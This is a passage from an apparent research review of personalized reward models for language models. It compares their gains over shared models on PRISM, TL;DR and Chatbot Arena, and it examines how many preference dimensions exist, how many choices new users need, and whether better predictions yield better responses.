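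The gains are also small for users seen in training, so they aren't explained by users being new. For seen users, meta reward modeling gained 0.5 points on PRISM and 0.9 on TL;DR with 100 choices per worker, slightly less than for unseen users. Even after training on 100 of a worker's choices, the model predicted that worker's other choices hardly better than a model that treated all workers alike.

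### One task, three shared models

Three teams have tested LoRe on TL;DR with 20 seen and 20 unseen workers and the same number of choices from each. LoRe's accuracy for unseen workers was 66.2%, 68.6% and 68.4%, and the shared model's was 60.0%, 67.8% and 64.3%. LoRe's gain ranged from 0.8 to 6.2 points, mainly because the shared model's accuracy varied so much.

The weaker shared models appear to have been poorly trained. In Bose and colleagues' experiment, raising the number of choices per seen worker from 100 to 150 improved the shared model by 4.3 points and LoRe by only 0.5, which cut LoRe's gain over the shared model to 2.4 points. The same change improved Cai and colleagues' shared model by 0.4 points, so their model had probably learned most of what it could from the first 100 choices.

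Xu and colleagues' method, PerSPL, adds a user's predicted preferences about unlabelled responses to the training data. It has the highest TL;DR accuracy in the table, 70.1% for unseen users, which is 5.8 points above their own shared model. But that shared model, at 64.3%, was slightly less accurate than the network it started from, which scored 64.6% before fine-tuning. Its standard deviation of 3.8 points suggests that fine-tuning improved accuracy in some runs and hurt it in others. PerSPL's gain would be 2.3 points over Cai and colleagues' shared model, even though that model appears to use an older network.

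Xu and colleagues tested PerSPL with some of its parts removed, and the results show how much the training settings matter. With only labelled choices, and without the term that centres its scores, PerSPL has the same design as LoRe and learns from the same data. This version reached 69.7% for unseen workers and 69.5% for seen workers, while LoRe, run with its developers' code, reached 68.4% and 65.3%. Different settings thus accounted for differences of 1.3 and 4.2 points, as large as many of the gains in the table. A shared model tuned with equal care might also have improved. The unlabelled responses added 0.6 points for unseen workers with 100 choices per seen worker, and nothing with 150.

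A weak baseline may also have inflated the earlier four-point gain that Dong and colleagues found for their five busiest annotators on TL;DR. Their personalized model reached 68%, about the same as Cai and colleagues' shared model, though the two studies used different annotators and test pairs.

*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* also reports an advantage over a shared model for unseen users on both PRISM and TL;DR. In its main tests, its method, VRF, retrains an entire 0.6-billion-parameter network, whereas LoRe, meta reward modeling and PerSPL train thin layers on a frozen 8-billion-parameter network. A small network has learned less about what generally makes a response good, so the quality of the shared baseline matters there too.

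### Gains from models that reason

P-GenRM uses three of a user's past choices to write an analysis of the user before it scores a response. On filtered PRISM pairs, its gain over the fine-tuned shared model was 2.0 points with 8 billion parameters and 2.8 with 70 billion. On Chatbot Arena, the gain was 5.5 points with 8 billion parameters and 2.3 with 70 billion. The 2.3-point gain is about the size of its standard error, but all four differences are positive. The version that combines 16 analyses of the user with 8 scores from similar users gained 4.8 points on PRISM and 8.7 on Chatbot Arena.

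However, P-GenRM differs from the shared model in more than personalization. The shared model gives a score directly, while P-GenRM reasons first, which may help it judge quality in general. It was also trained on analyses written by o3, a larger OpenAI model. Finally, P-GenRM averages 24 scores, which would probably make an unpersonalized judge more accurate too.

Zhang and colleagues' tests of the separate training stages suggest that these other differences matter. After learning only to imitate the written analyses, P-GenRM scored 66.8% on Chatbot Arena and 57.1% on PRISM, below the shared model on both. Reinforcement learning then raised these scores to 71.1% and 63.8%. This stage rewarded the model for predicting users' choices correctly and for writing analyses that covered their stated or inferred preferences. A model rewarded for correct predictions learns to use the person's history,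 but it also learns what most people in the dataset like. Giving the same training to a reasoning model without access to users' histories would separate the two effects, but Zhang and colleagues don't report such a test.

They do report a comparison in which only the information about the user changes. On a sample of 15% of the PRISM data, o3 predicted 62.4% of choices correctly with no information about the user, and 64.0% when it first inferred a persona. Accuracy rose to 66.2% when o3 also received the participant's own account of how a chatbot should behave and their ratings of how much qualities such as factuality and creativity mattered to them. More than half of the 3.8-point gain therefore came from what participants said about themselves, which a model that sees only choices wouldn't have.

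o3's accuracy on the filtered PRISM pairs rose more, from 56.3% to 63.9%, when it followed Zhang and colleagues' full scoring instructions. But those instructions also have the model draw up weighted criteria and score each response against them, so the improvement isn't all due to knowing the user. Even then, o3 was only 0.6 points more accurate than the much smaller fine-tuned shared model.

### Frequent users of Chatbot Arena

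Xu and colleagues tested on frequent Chatbot Arena users. They removed ties but didn't filter the pairs for disagreement, so their test is closer to ordinary use. The off-the-shelf reward model was right 76.9% of the time for unseen users, and the shared model 78.1%. Shared models had scored about ten points lower on PersonalRewardBench's disputed pairs, although the users there were different.

With 12 choices from each new user, LoRe scored 0.3 points above the shared model. GPO scored 0.4 points below it and meta reward modeling 0.9 below. Only PerSPL had a sizeable gain, at 2.9 points.

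The 38 people had 571 test pairs in total, so the 19 who were unseen in any one run had about 285. A gain of 2.9 points is about eight more correct predictions. Xu and colleagues give a 95% interval of 1.1 to 4.3 points for PerSPL's advantage over LoRe, but none for its advantage over the shared model. They calculated the interval by resampling five runs, each of which divided the same 38 people differently, so it is weak evidence of how PerSPL would do with another 38 people.

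PerSPL also learned from 3,166 responses that the shared model didn't use. Methods exist for training shared models on unlabelled responses, but Xu and colleagues left them out of the comparison because they don't personalize. Including one would have shown how much of the 2.9 points comes from the extra responses.

### Too few choices per person

Shared and personalized models both fail to predict many of people's choices. Kirk and colleagues' follow-up with PRISM participants suggested that people choose against their own tastes about 12% of the time. If so, a model that captured those tastes perfectly would be right about 88% of the time. The personalized models on PRISM mostly score around 65%. Modeling individuals better and improving the shared model could each close part of this gap, but the existing experiments don't show how much each could contribute.

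The datasets are also a poor match for someone who uses the same chatbot every day. PRISM has many people but only a few conversations with each. TL;DR has thousands of choices per person, but from only 40 workers doing a single task. On Chatbot Arena, even the frequent users in Xu and colleagues' test each supplied no more than 25 choices for training. A company could learn from hundreds of a customer's conversations, on whatever subjects that person cares about. Ryan and colleagues wrote in 2025 that academic researchers had no large dataset of this kind, and suggested building one from people who keep using a chatbot and giving it feedback.

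## How many preference types or dimensions are there?

In tests with real users, two basis reward functions predict people's choices about as well as any larger number. One can score what nearly everyone wants, and the other can then describe a single way in which people differ. Researchers who report larger numbers, such as 13 or 21, have either counted something else or simulated users with differences they chose themselves. But the existing data can support only two functions, and people may differ in many more ways.

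### Types, dimensions and reasons

A dimension is one way people differ, such as how long they like an answer to be. A preference type is a group of people who share a position on every dimension. If people differ in whether they prefer short or long answers, a formal or casual tone, and jokes or no jokes, these three dimensions make eight types (2 × 2 × 2). A mixture model needs a separate reward function for each type, while a weighted sum needs only three basis functions, or four if one scores qualities that everyone likes.

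The same population can give very different counts depending on whether we count types or dimensions. For one test, Shenfeld and colleagues simulated users from seven attributes, each with two settings: length, formality, humour, politeness, enthusiasm, confidence and how engaging the response is. Each user cared about two of the seven. There are 21 ways to pick two attributes and four ways to set them, which makes 84 types. If every user had cared about all seven, there would have been 128 types, but still seven dimensions.

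The reason for a single choice may not distinguish one person from another. If everyone prefers accurate answers, accuracy may be the reason for thousands of choices, but a shared model can learn that preference. One dimension can also produce two reasons. When people disagree about length, some pick a response because it is concise and others because it is thorough.

### Accuracy as the number grows

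Several teams have varied the number of prototypes or basis functions in a model and measured how well it predicted choices. Only two of the tests below used real people's choices.

| Method | Users | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Meta reward modeling (Cai and colleagues) | Real | Two basis functions did slightly better than one, and more made no noticeable difference |
| PAL on generated images (Chen and colleagues) | Real | One prototype was enough to beat the best earlier model |
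| PAL in simulation (Chen and colleagues) | Simulated from several prototypes | Several prototypes were 7% more accurate than one |
| RFM (Barreto and colleagues) | Simulated from 13 likes and dislikes | With 32 or more features, accuracy hardly fell as users disagreed more |
| PReF (Shenfeld and colleagues) | GPT-4o playing PRISM participants | Accuracy improved little beyond six basis functions |

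Cai and colleagues tried a wide range of numbers of basis functions and settled on two. They also replaced the weighted basis functions with a single network and adjusted all of it to each user. Accuracy for unseen PRISM users fell from 64.9% to 63.8%, slightly below the 64.2% of a shared model. Cai and colleagues conclude that several basis functions capture diverse preferences better than one network does. But the single network also had far more parameters to fit to the same few choices. The drop may therefore be due to overfitting to each user, and it is weak evidence about how many dimensions people's preferences have.

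The image data may have contained little disagreement because people followed common instructions and a small share of them supplied much of the data. To check that PAL could detect disagreement, Chen and colleagues added colour filters to some images and created two groups of users, one preferring red tones and the other blue. When the data had equal numbers of filtered and original pairs, PAL reached 95.2% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for a shared model. PAL can therefore detect a second type when the difference is this stark, but real differences in taste would probably be much weaker and harder to detect.

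The number of preference types or dimensions found in simulated data tends to match the number the researchers built in. Chen and colleagues used two prototypes for the relabelled Reddit summaries, which had two built-in types. The users in LoRe's PersonalLLM tests were mixes of ten reward models, so ten functions would be enough to describe all of them. Such tests show whether an algorithm can recover a known structure, but they can't be used to estimate how many types or dimensions people's preferences have.

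The best number of functions can differ from the number of dimensions. Barreto and colleagues' users differed in 13 ways, yet RFM needed at least 32 learned features before disagreement had almost no effect on its accuracy. RFM had to infer the 13 properties from choices alone, and may have needed several rough features to approximate a single property. Having too many types can also be harmless. On the relabelled Reddit summaries, where the right number of types was two, Chen and colleagues report 91.1% accuracy on seen users for a version of Li and colleagues' method with five clusters, and 91.0% for a version with a separate embedding for every user. Those two results alone would not have revealed the right number.

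GPT-4o made the judgements behind PReF's six functions, using profiles of real PRISM participants. Each pair it judged consisted of an original response and a version that another language model had rewritten to suit a randomly chosen participant. The six dimensions therefore depend partly on how one model rewrites text and how another interprets a profile. Kirk and colleagues found that GPT-4o's simulated participants were much more alike than the real ones, so six could well be too low for real people.

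A population can also contain several real groups that are too similar for telling them apart to improve predictions much. In Chidambaram and colleagues' simulation based on opinion polls from four countries, even using the true country labels barely raised accuracy.

### Twenty-one categories of reasons

Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025) report the largest number in this literature in *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*. They started with 33,000 Chatbot Arena conversations and kept the 18,319 that were in English, had a single prompt and didn't end in a tie. GPT-4o was given each prompt, both responses and the person's choice, and listed the most likely reasons for that choice. After the wording was tidied, 4,469 distinct reasons remained. GPT-4o then merged similar reasons into 230 categories, and the researchers kept the 21 that applied to at least 1% of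 the choices.

Clarity is the most common of the 21 categories. GPT-4o gave it as a reason for 48% of choices, thoroughness for 39%, accuracy for 29%, conciseness and relevance for 15% each, and humour for only 1.4%. It gave two reasons for most choices. Clarity, thoroughness and accuracy make up about 60% of all labels.

Vodrahalli and colleagues write in their abstract that the 21 categories capture over 89% of "preference variation across individuals". In the main text, the 89% is the share of the 4,469 distinct reasons, and in a diagram it is the share of the dataset. But the counts of distinct reasons per category in their tables add up to 2,752, or 62% of the 4,469. The 89% could be the share of all the reasons GPT-4o gave, counting repeats, because the most common reasons would fall into the largest categories.

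On any of these readings, the figure measures how many reasons the categories cover, not how much people differ, because the analysis never groups choices by person. If one person had made all 18,319 choices, the same procedure could have produced the same 21 categories and 89%. Vodrahalli and colleagues compare their result to the Big Five personality traits and to "eigenfaces", a small set of images that can be combined to approximate most faces. Both come from data with a separate record for each person or face, so it is possible to measure how much of the variation between people or faces a few components explain.

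Much of the variation between reasons has sources other than personal taste, including the subject of the prompt and the quality of the responses, and a shared model can learn the effects of both. GPT-4o almost never gave humour as a reason when the prompt was about computing, but gave it much more often for prompts about the arts. Someone who asks for a Python function and then a limerick will therefore produce two different reasons without any change in taste. The chatbots also ranged from GPT-4 to small and much weaker models, so many people who chose the "clearer" or "more accurate" response were probably just choosing the better one.

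The number 21 also depends on the 1% threshold. A 2% threshold would have left 13 categories, and a 5% threshold seven. Opposite preferences also count separately, because the researchers asked GPT-4o to phrase every preference as wanting more of something. Preferring short answers counts as "conciseness" and preferring long ones as "thoroughness", though the two might be ends of a single dimension.

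Chatbots rank differently across the categories. GPT-4 ranked first over all the choices but third on those that GPT-4o attributed to conciseness, where GPT-3.5 Turbo came first. Vodrahalli and colleagues also fine-tuned two small language models on the choices in each category and had another model judge whether their responses had changed as intended. Of the 42 combinations of model and category, 14 improved significantly and three got worse. Conciseness improved in both models, and responses became about 60% shorter. Clarity didn't improve significantly in either model, and in one it got worse. The researchers give several possible technical reasons for the weak results, including small samples and untuned settings. Another possibility is that "clarity", which covers 474 distinct reasons and nearly half of all choices, is too broad to be a single quality.

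### The check with 50 human raters

GPT-4o had to give a reason for every choice, even if the person had clicked on the wrong response. To test whether its explanations were plausible, Vodrahalli and colleagues recruited 50 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for finding study participants. Each person saw 20 pairs of responses and ticked the reasons why one response was preferred, choosing from five reasons and "other". One of the five was GPT-4o's own reason for that pair, and the researchers drew the other four from the same category, the same topic, both, or the whole collection.

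The raters ticked GPT-4o's reason more than 70% of the time. They also ticked a random reason from the same category more often than a random reason from the whole collection, so the categories seem to group related reasons. They ticked "other" only 8.35% of the time, so Vodrahalli and colleagues conclude that the 21 categories cover more than 90% of real human preferences.

That conclusion doesn't follow, because the raters weren't explaining their own choices. The researchers told them that most people preferred the first response and asked why, although each choice in the dataset came from a single Arena user. This encourages raters to think of reasons that would appeal to almost anyone, which are the least useful for telling users apart. And since the list always included an explanation written for that pair, a rater would seldom need "other", whether the researchers had kept seven categories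 or 100. The check is evidence that GPT-4o's explanations are plausible reasons to prefer a response, but it can't show that the original users had those reasons or that they differed from one another in 21 ways.

### Thirteen persona clusters

Ryan and colleagues came closer to counting types, because they grouped descriptions of people. They used LLoom, which clusters texts with a language model, and found 13 clusters among SynthesizeMe's personas of Chatbot Arena users. The largest are "Analytical Depth" (93 personas), "Structured Information" (82) and "Curious Learner" (79). The smallest are "Humor and Playfulness" and "Social & Environmental Concerns" (eight each).

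These clusters don't divide users neatly into 13 types. Their sizes add up to 581, but the benchmark has only 131 Chatbot Arena users, so either many personas belong to several clusters or the personas came from a larger pool. Several names would also fit the same person, since someone who values analytical depth may well want structured information and accuracy too.

The clusters are also only as reliable as the personas, and SynthesizeMe's PRISM personas often fitted randomly chosen users too. If the Arena personas are similar, much of the text LLoom sorted would fit many people. Ryan and colleagues offer the clusters as a way to learn about a chatbot's users, and don't use them to predict choices. Zhang and colleagues did use clusters of written descriptions for prediction, and sorted the descriptions into 50 groups. Neither number is an estimate of how many types of people exist, since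 a clustering method can divide the same texts into fewer or more groups.

### Choosing the number

Adding a basis function can't worsen the best possible fit to the training choices, because its weight can be zero. In practice the fit nearly always improves, if only because the new function captures some noise, so the fit doesn't show how many functions to use.

Chen and colleagues recommend choosing the number of prototypes by cross-validation, which means testing each candidate number on data held out from training. For a model intended for new users, the held-out data should come from people who were not in the training data. A prototype that suits only one training user helps predict that person's other choices, so testing on those choices can favour too many prototypes. A better procedure divides people into training, validation and test users. Researchers train a model with each candidate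 number on the training users, adapt it to each validation user with a few of their choices, and measure how well it predicts the rest. They then report the winning model's accuracy on the test users, because the highest of several noisy validation scores is probably partly luck.

Small improvements are easy to miss. Suppose a model with three functions is half a percentage point more accurate than one with two, and the two models disagree on 10% of pairs. Detecting that difference at two standard errors would take about 16,000 independent pairs. The filtered PRISM data contain 16,705 pairs in total, and many of them overlap. So even if accuracy doesn't noticeably improve beyond two functions, there could be a few more dimensions that each add a fraction of a point.

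Adding a dimension on which people really differ can also make predictions worse. Suppose people differ in how much they value humour, and their weights on it average zero with a standard deviation of 0.5. Someone one standard deviation above the average has a 62% chance of choosing a response that scores one point higher on humour and is otherwise equal. If all of a new user's choices are between responses one point apart on humour, the standard error of the estimated weight is about 2 divided by the square root of the number of choices. With four choices it is 1, twice the standard deviation between people, and predictions would be better if the model set everyone's weight to zero. Estimating the weight only becomes worthwhile after about 16 choices, or more if the model also estimates other weights from the same choices.

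Pulling uncertain weights towards the average prevents most of this damage, but it can't supply the missing information. In the humour example, the best compromise between the average and a user's four choices removes only a fifth of the variance in the weight. A researcher who compared models with and without a humour dimension would probably see no difference, even though people's tastes in humour vary.

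Real datasets have this problem. In Bose and colleagues' PRISM test, unseen users supplied about four choices each. In the Reddit summary tests, the basis functions came from only 20 workers, whose tastes may not have included all those that matter. Chen and colleagues' error bound for PAL shows the same trade-off. Going from two prototypes to eight doubles the part of the bound that comes from locating a new user, and offsetting that increase takes four times as many choices from that user. In their simulations, PAL also identified the true number of prototypes more accurately as the training users supplied more choices.

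The number of preference dimensions a method can find also depends on the responses people compare. If none of the pairs differ in humour, for example, no method can detect that people disagree about it. Shenfeld and colleagues avoided this problem in their seven-attribute test by having GPT-4o write responses with contrasting traits. Ordinary chatbots give fairly similar answers to many questions, so their responses may reveal fewer of the ways people differ.

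A more direct approach would be to have many people judge the same pairs, then use principal component analysis to find the patterns that account for most of the differences between people. Shenfeld and colleagues did something close to this with GPT-4o's judgements for PRISM. The strength of successive patterns levelled off at about the same point as accuracy did, so they suggest using that point as a quick way to choose the number of functions. But their table of users and pairs was only about 3% full, and PRISM's real choices can't fill it because users didn't judge the same pairs.

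Even a full table of real judgements would need careful analysis, because random choices produce patterns too. If 84 people flipped coins to judge 100 pairs, the strongest pattern would account for about three and a half times as much variation as the average one. Researchers can allow for this by shuffling the answers to each pair among the people. This keeps each response's overall popularity but breaks any link between one person's choices on different pairs. A pattern in the real table then counts as a dimension only if it is stronger than those in the shuffled tables.

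## How many choices must a new user supply, and who gains?

For simulated users, a personalized model typically overtakes a shared one within five to ten choices, and most of the improvement comes in the first 30. There is no reliable figure for real people because the published curves disagree. People whose tastes differ from the majority's have the most to gain, but a model also takes longest to recognize them.

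### What one choice reveals

Suppose there are two equally common preference types. On a typical pair, one type picks the shorter response 65% of the time and the other picks it 35% of the time. Finding out which type a new user belongs to takes one bit of information, the amount in a fair coin flip. A single choice supplies

I = 1 − H(0.65), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Once we know the type, the remaining uncertainty about the choice is H(0.65) = 0.934 bits, so each choice carries about 0.07 bits. Four choices carry at most 0.26 bits, roughly a quarter of what is needed.

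When the types are equally common, the best rule is to choose the response style the user picked more often, and to guess if there is a tie.

| Choices supplied | Chance of identifying the type | Accuracy on the next choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 65.0% | 54.5% |
| 4 | 71.8% | 56.5% |
| 9 | 82.8% | 59.8% |
| 17 | 90.1% | 62.0% |
| 29 | 95.2% | 63.6% |

After four choices, the model still puts more than a quarter of users in the wrong type. The fourth choice doesn't improve on three, because it can at most turn a two-to-one lead into a tie. Even if every user's type were known, accuracy would be only 65%.

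The information in a choice falls with the square of the gap between the types. If the types pick the shorter response 55% and 45% of the time, a choice carries 0.007 bits, about a ninth as much. Choices on pairs where the types agree carry none. If the types differed on only a third of pairs, a user would need to make about 51 choices to supply the 17 useful ones in the table.

Simulated users who never choose against their tastes can supply up to one bit of information per choice. Barreto and colleagues gave each simulated user 13 likes and dislikes, with a 70% chance of liking each property. Those preferences amount to about 11.5 bits, so ten choices can't identify a typical user completely, however well the pairs are chosen. Real participants in PRISM supplied about four noisy choices each in Bose and colleagues' test.

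### Measured curves

Two teams report accuracy when a user supplies very few choices. Barreto and colleagues' model, RFM, fits weights on learned features. Zhang and colleagues' model, P-GenRM, writes an analysis of the user before scoring.

| Choices supplied | RFM, simulated users | P-GenRM, Chatbot Arena |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shared model | 62.6% | 67.2% |
| 1 | 54.8% | 59.8% |
| 2 | – | 64.6% |
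| 3 | 57.5% | 72.7% |
| 4 | – | 72.5% |
| 5 | 58.9% | – |
| 10 | 70.5% | – |
| 30 | 76.6% | – |
| 50 | 77.7% | – |
| 90 | 79.0% | – |

Both models start well below the shared one. A model that ignored a user's first choice could still predict what most people like, so the early deficit comes from how these models use the data. RFM has 32 weights to fit, and apparently nothing keeps them close to the average user's when choices are scarce. Part of each curve's rise is recovery from this poor start, so the number of choices a model needs to overtake the shared one depends on the method as much as on how much the choices reveal.

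RFM gains 1.4 points between three and five choices, then 11.6 between five and ten. Barreto and colleagues added the results for one, three and five choices to an existing experiment, so a difference between runs may account for some of the second gain. They conclude that a user can replace the generic model with a personal one by ranking 30 pairs. That holds for their simulated users, who make no mistakes.

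P-GenRM's curve is odder. It rises eight points when a third choice is added and doesn't rise with a fourth. Zhang and colleagues suggest that three choices are the minimum for judging whether a preference is consistent, but the information in a user's choices should build up gradually, with no jump at three. They also trained a separate version of the model for each number of choices, so the curve reflects both how informative the choices are and how well each version learned to use them.

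Ryan and colleagues tested SynthesizeMe, which writes a profile of the user, with 2 to 15 choices per person on Chatbot Arena. Accuracy rose by almost 0.8 percentage points per extra choice, and with five choices SynthesizeMe beat the same 70-billion-parameter language model judging without a profile. That unpersonalized judge is a weak baseline, scoring 56.7% on the full test, while a shared reward model fine-tuned from the same language model scored 71.5%. If accuracy kept rising at the same rate, a user would need about 23 choices to reach the shared model's level.

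The set of users also changes along the curve, because Ryan and colleagues included only users who had made at least the number of choices plotted at each point. The median user had seven pairs, so the right-hand part of the curve describes the most active users, who may be easier to predict for other reasons. Using the same users at every point and hiding some of their choices would avoid this problem.

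Ryan and colleagues preferred Chatbot Arena for this test because 15 choices there may cover 15 subjects. A PRISM participant's choices often come from the same conversation, so later ones add less information.

Group preference optimization (GPO), which predicts a user's next choice from embeddings of earlier ones, did well when new users supplied more choices. Dong and colleagues gave it 30, 100 or 300 choices from a new PersonalLLM user. It came close to their upper limit, the accuracy of a separate model trained on about 100,000 of that user's choices. Using the reward model of the most similar existing user was only slightly better than using the shared model. They take this as evidence against simple matching, but the dataset has only eight users, so there may have been no similar user to match.

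In a seven-attribute simulation, Shenfeld and colleagues' PReF method scored 77% after five answers, 83% after ten and 85% after 20. A separate model for each user needed about 25 times as many answers to match PReF. The paper calls these percentages win rates in one place and a measure of ranking accuracy in another, so they are useful mainly for showing that improvement slows after ten answers.

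### The disagreement over LoRe

Bose and colleagues report that LoRe's accuracy rises steadily with each extra choice on all three of their datasets. In their test, PAL improves more slowly and VPL hardly at all. Cai and colleagues found almost the reverse. Every method improved, but VPL and GPO were ahead of LoRe when users had supplied few choices, and LoRe gained noticeably only after they had supplied more.

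The two teams' overall results for LoRe conflict, and the unexplained conflict also affects how to read these curves. On PRISM, LoRe does worse than the shared model in Cai and colleagues' experiment, so any rise in their curve only narrows the gap, whereas in Bose and colleagues' experiment LoRe does better than the shared model and the same rise adds to its lead.

*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* presents a third set of curves. LoRe and PReF improve as users supply more choices, but the paper's own method, VRF, leads even after one choice per user. The paper attributes this lead to VRF's encoder, which infers the new user's preferences. This explanation is plausible for the PersonalLLM simulation, where nearly all users belong to one of ten types and never make mistakes, so one choice can rule out several types.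 It is much less plausible for the Reddit summaries, where a single noisy choice reveals very little about a worker. Most of VRF's lead after one choice there probably comes from the part of the model that all users share.

### Choosing informative questions

In the first example, one type picks the first response in a typical pair 65% of the time and the other 35%, but some pairs will separate the types better. Suppose the rates for a pair are 90% and 10%. One choice on that pair gives 0.53 bits of information about the user's type, eight times as much as a choice on a typical pair, and identifies the type with 90% probability. It would take choices on 17 typical pairs to identify the type with the same probability.

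PReF looks for such pairs by asking the user to compare the two responses whose score difference is most uncertain. To measure how much the user's past answers have already revealed, it weights each one in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is the model's current probability that the user prefers one of the two responses. An answer with a probability of 50% counts 0.25, and one with a probability of 90% counts 0.09, because a predictable answer adds little information.

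With simulated users, 15 questions chosen this way performed as well as more than 40 random ones. Shenfeld and colleagues later put 15 questions to each of 28 volunteers but didn't compare chosen questions with random ones, so the saving could be larger or smaller for real people. Dong and colleagues cite evidence that people are less consistent when two responses barely differ, so strongly contrasting pairs may also lead to fewer mistaken choices. But PReF's questions can only cover differences that its basis reward functions already represent.

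Answering questions also takes the user's time. *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (2025) describes a system that generates a pool of responses to the user's prompt, asks the user to compare pairs from it, and selects a final response. According to the paper, two established ways of choosing comparisons often take many questions in practice. One picks the comparison expected to reduce uncertainty most, and the other balances trying new options against showing ones that have already done well.

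Asking users to compare responses can also expose them to poor ones, which matters if they have to learn something from them. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, 2026) studies a tutoring system that answers each question in two of six teaching styles and records which answer the student prefers. It measures failure by "strong regret", which adds up how far both displayed answers fall short of the best available one. If the best answer is worth 10 to a student and the system shows answers worth 9 and 4, the regret is 1 + 6 = 7. A pair that contrasts two styles may reveal a lot about the student, but one of the answers is likely to be poor. Language models simulate the students, so the benchmark doesn't measure how much real students would mind.

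### Why a small average gain can hide a large one

Before the next student arrives, Puech's baseline method learns a mixture of user types from completed sessions. Accounting for how common each type is improves predictions on average, but it also makes the method slower to identify a student of a rare type.

If one of the 65/35 types instead makes up 80% of the population, a shared model always predicts that type's favourite. A personalized model starts with an 80% probability that a new user belongs to the majority, and changes its prediction only if at least four of the user's first five choices are for the minority type's favourite. That happens for 43% of minority users and 5% of majority users.

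| | Majority type | Minority type | Everyone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shared model | 65.0% | 35.0% | 59.0% |
| Personalized model, five choices | 63.4% | 47.9% | 60.3% |
| Gain | −1.6 points | +12.9 points | +1.3 points |

An average gain of 1.3 points can therefore consist of a large gain for a few users and a small loss for the rest. The gains in the best-controlled tests with real people are about this size. Even with its large gain, the minority gets a personalized model that is less accurate than a coin flip. If the model did not account for how common each type is, it would score 57.9% for both types. That would be ten points better for the minority, but the average would fall below the shared model's.

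*PAFO* proposes measures that would reveal such a pattern. It reports accuracy separately for minority and majority users and fits a line to show how much accuracy rises as users' tastes become more mainstream. In one of its simulated populations, the minority is the least mainstream 15% of users. In another, two types make up 60% and 25% of users, and three minority types make up 5% each.

### A simulated user whom the majority outvotes

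Dong and colleagues' shared model failed to capture the preferences of the PersonalLLM user who agrees with the majority vote only 33% of the time. A separate reward model for that user did capture them, while the personalized model, which has an embedding for each user, captured them only partly.

Both of these models had the user's own choices in their training data, and neither can take on a new user without further training. Among the methods they compare, Dong and colleagues credit only GPO and VPL with adapting to new users, and they rate both as failing to protect minority users. The study therefore provides little evidence that any of these methods would work well for an unseen user with unusual tastes.

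A user who disagrees with the majority this often should at least be easy to identify. Over ten choices, someone who agrees with the majority 33% of the time has a 93% chance of agreeing five times or fewer, compared with 3% for someone who agrees 80% of the time. A milder or more specific difference would take many more choices to detect. This user is also a reward model, so some of its disagreement may come from flaws in its training rather than from preferences a person might hold.

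No comparable result exists for real people. None of the five most active Reddit annotators is a minority user in this sense. PRISM participants didn't judge the same pairs, so nobody can calculate how often each one agrees with the majority.

### The worst-served tenth of PRISM users

To find badly served users, Cai and colleagues instead ranked people by the model's accuracy for each person. For unseen PRISM users, meta reward modeling averaged 64.9% accuracy overall but only 37.9% for the worst tenth, below the 50% expected from guessing. Cai and colleagues attribute such low scores to users' unusual or inconsistent preferences, and say their method serves these users better than competing methods do.

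But a ranking by test accuracy also picks out users who were unlucky. Suppose the model has a 65% chance of being right on every pair for every user. With four test pairs per person, 1.5% of users would score zero and another 11.1% would score 25%. The lowest-scoring tenth would average 21%, even though the model is equally accurate for everyone.

| | Worst 10% | Worst 20% | Worst 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
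| Luck alone, 10 test pairs each | 37.4% | 43.7% | 52.8% |
| Meta reward modeling on PRISM | 37.9% | 43.9% | 53.2% |

With ten test pairs per user, chance alone reproduces all three published figures to within half a percentage point. With 20 pairs, the worst tenth of users would average 46% by chance, so the published 37.9% would suggest real differences between users.

The right comparison depends on how many test pairs each participant contributed. Participants averaged about six conversations, and half of each person's data went into the test set. One pair per conversation would give each person three or four test pairs, but the true number must be higher if the scores come from single test runs, because chance alone would then put the worst tenth far below 37.9%. Several pairs per conversation could easily give ten or more. Pairs from the same conversation overlap, though, so 20 of them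 may provide only about as much information as ten independent ones. The 37.9% figure is therefore not evidence that a tenth of users are served worse than the rest, though it doesn't rule that out.

Cai and colleagues' other experiments also give little sign of a distinct group that better training could help. Removing the learned starting point hurt the worst tenth of users no more than users as a whole, and removing the extra emphasis on hard-to-predict users lowered the worst tenth's score by only 0.7 points. When the researchers concentrated that emphasis on the hardest tenth of users in each batch instead of the hardest half, even the worst-served users did no better. We would expect this if many of the "hard" users were just unlucky or inconsistent.

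The Reddit summaries provide a more reliable test because each worker has nearly 1,900 test pairs, so luck moves an individual score by only about one point. Cai and colleagues also found sharp drops for the workers who were hardest to predict, but they mention scores below chance only for PRISM. However, the Reddit data has only 20 unseen workers, so the worst tenth is two people.

On PRISM, the model may be less accurate for some users by chance or because it serves them poorly. To tell which, researchers could split each user's test conversations in half, find the tenth of users with the lowest accuracy on one half, and measure accuracy for those users on the other. If the model serves everyone equally well, its accuracy for that group should be about 65% on the second half.

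## Do better predictions give people better responses?

On current evidence, better predictions don't reliably give people better responses. In studies that measured both, a reward model's accuracy has been a poor guide to the quality of the text it helps produce. Two studies found that people prefer personalized responses to default ones about two-thirds of the time, but neither compared personalized responses with those from a strong shared model.

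### From a score to a response

Developers can use a reward model's scores to pick the best of N responses (best-of-N sampling) or to train the language model. Training a separate copy for every user would be very expensive, though. A third method, reward-guided decoding, steers the language model word by word. From the most likely next words, it picks the one with the highest value of log π + λr, where π is the probability the language model assigns to the word, r is the word's reward, and λ sets how strongly the reward affects the choice.

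A more accurate reward model can leave the response unchanged or make it worse with any of these methods. Suppose a user ranks four responses A, B, C, D, from best to worst, and three reward models rank them as follows.

| Reward model | Its ranking | Pairs in the right order | Response the user sees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shared | A, D, C, B | 3 of 6 | A |
| First personalized | A, B, C, D | 6 of 6 | A |
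| Second personalized | C, A, B, D | 4 of 6 | C |

The first personalized model ranks every pair correctly, but the user gets the same response as with the shared model. The second is also more accurate than the shared model, but it gives the user their third choice. With 16 candidates there are 120 pairs, and only 15 of them include the best response. A model that gets those 15 right and orders the rest at random is 56% accurate and always picks the best response. A model whose only mistake is swapping the top two is over 99% accurate but always picks the second-best response.

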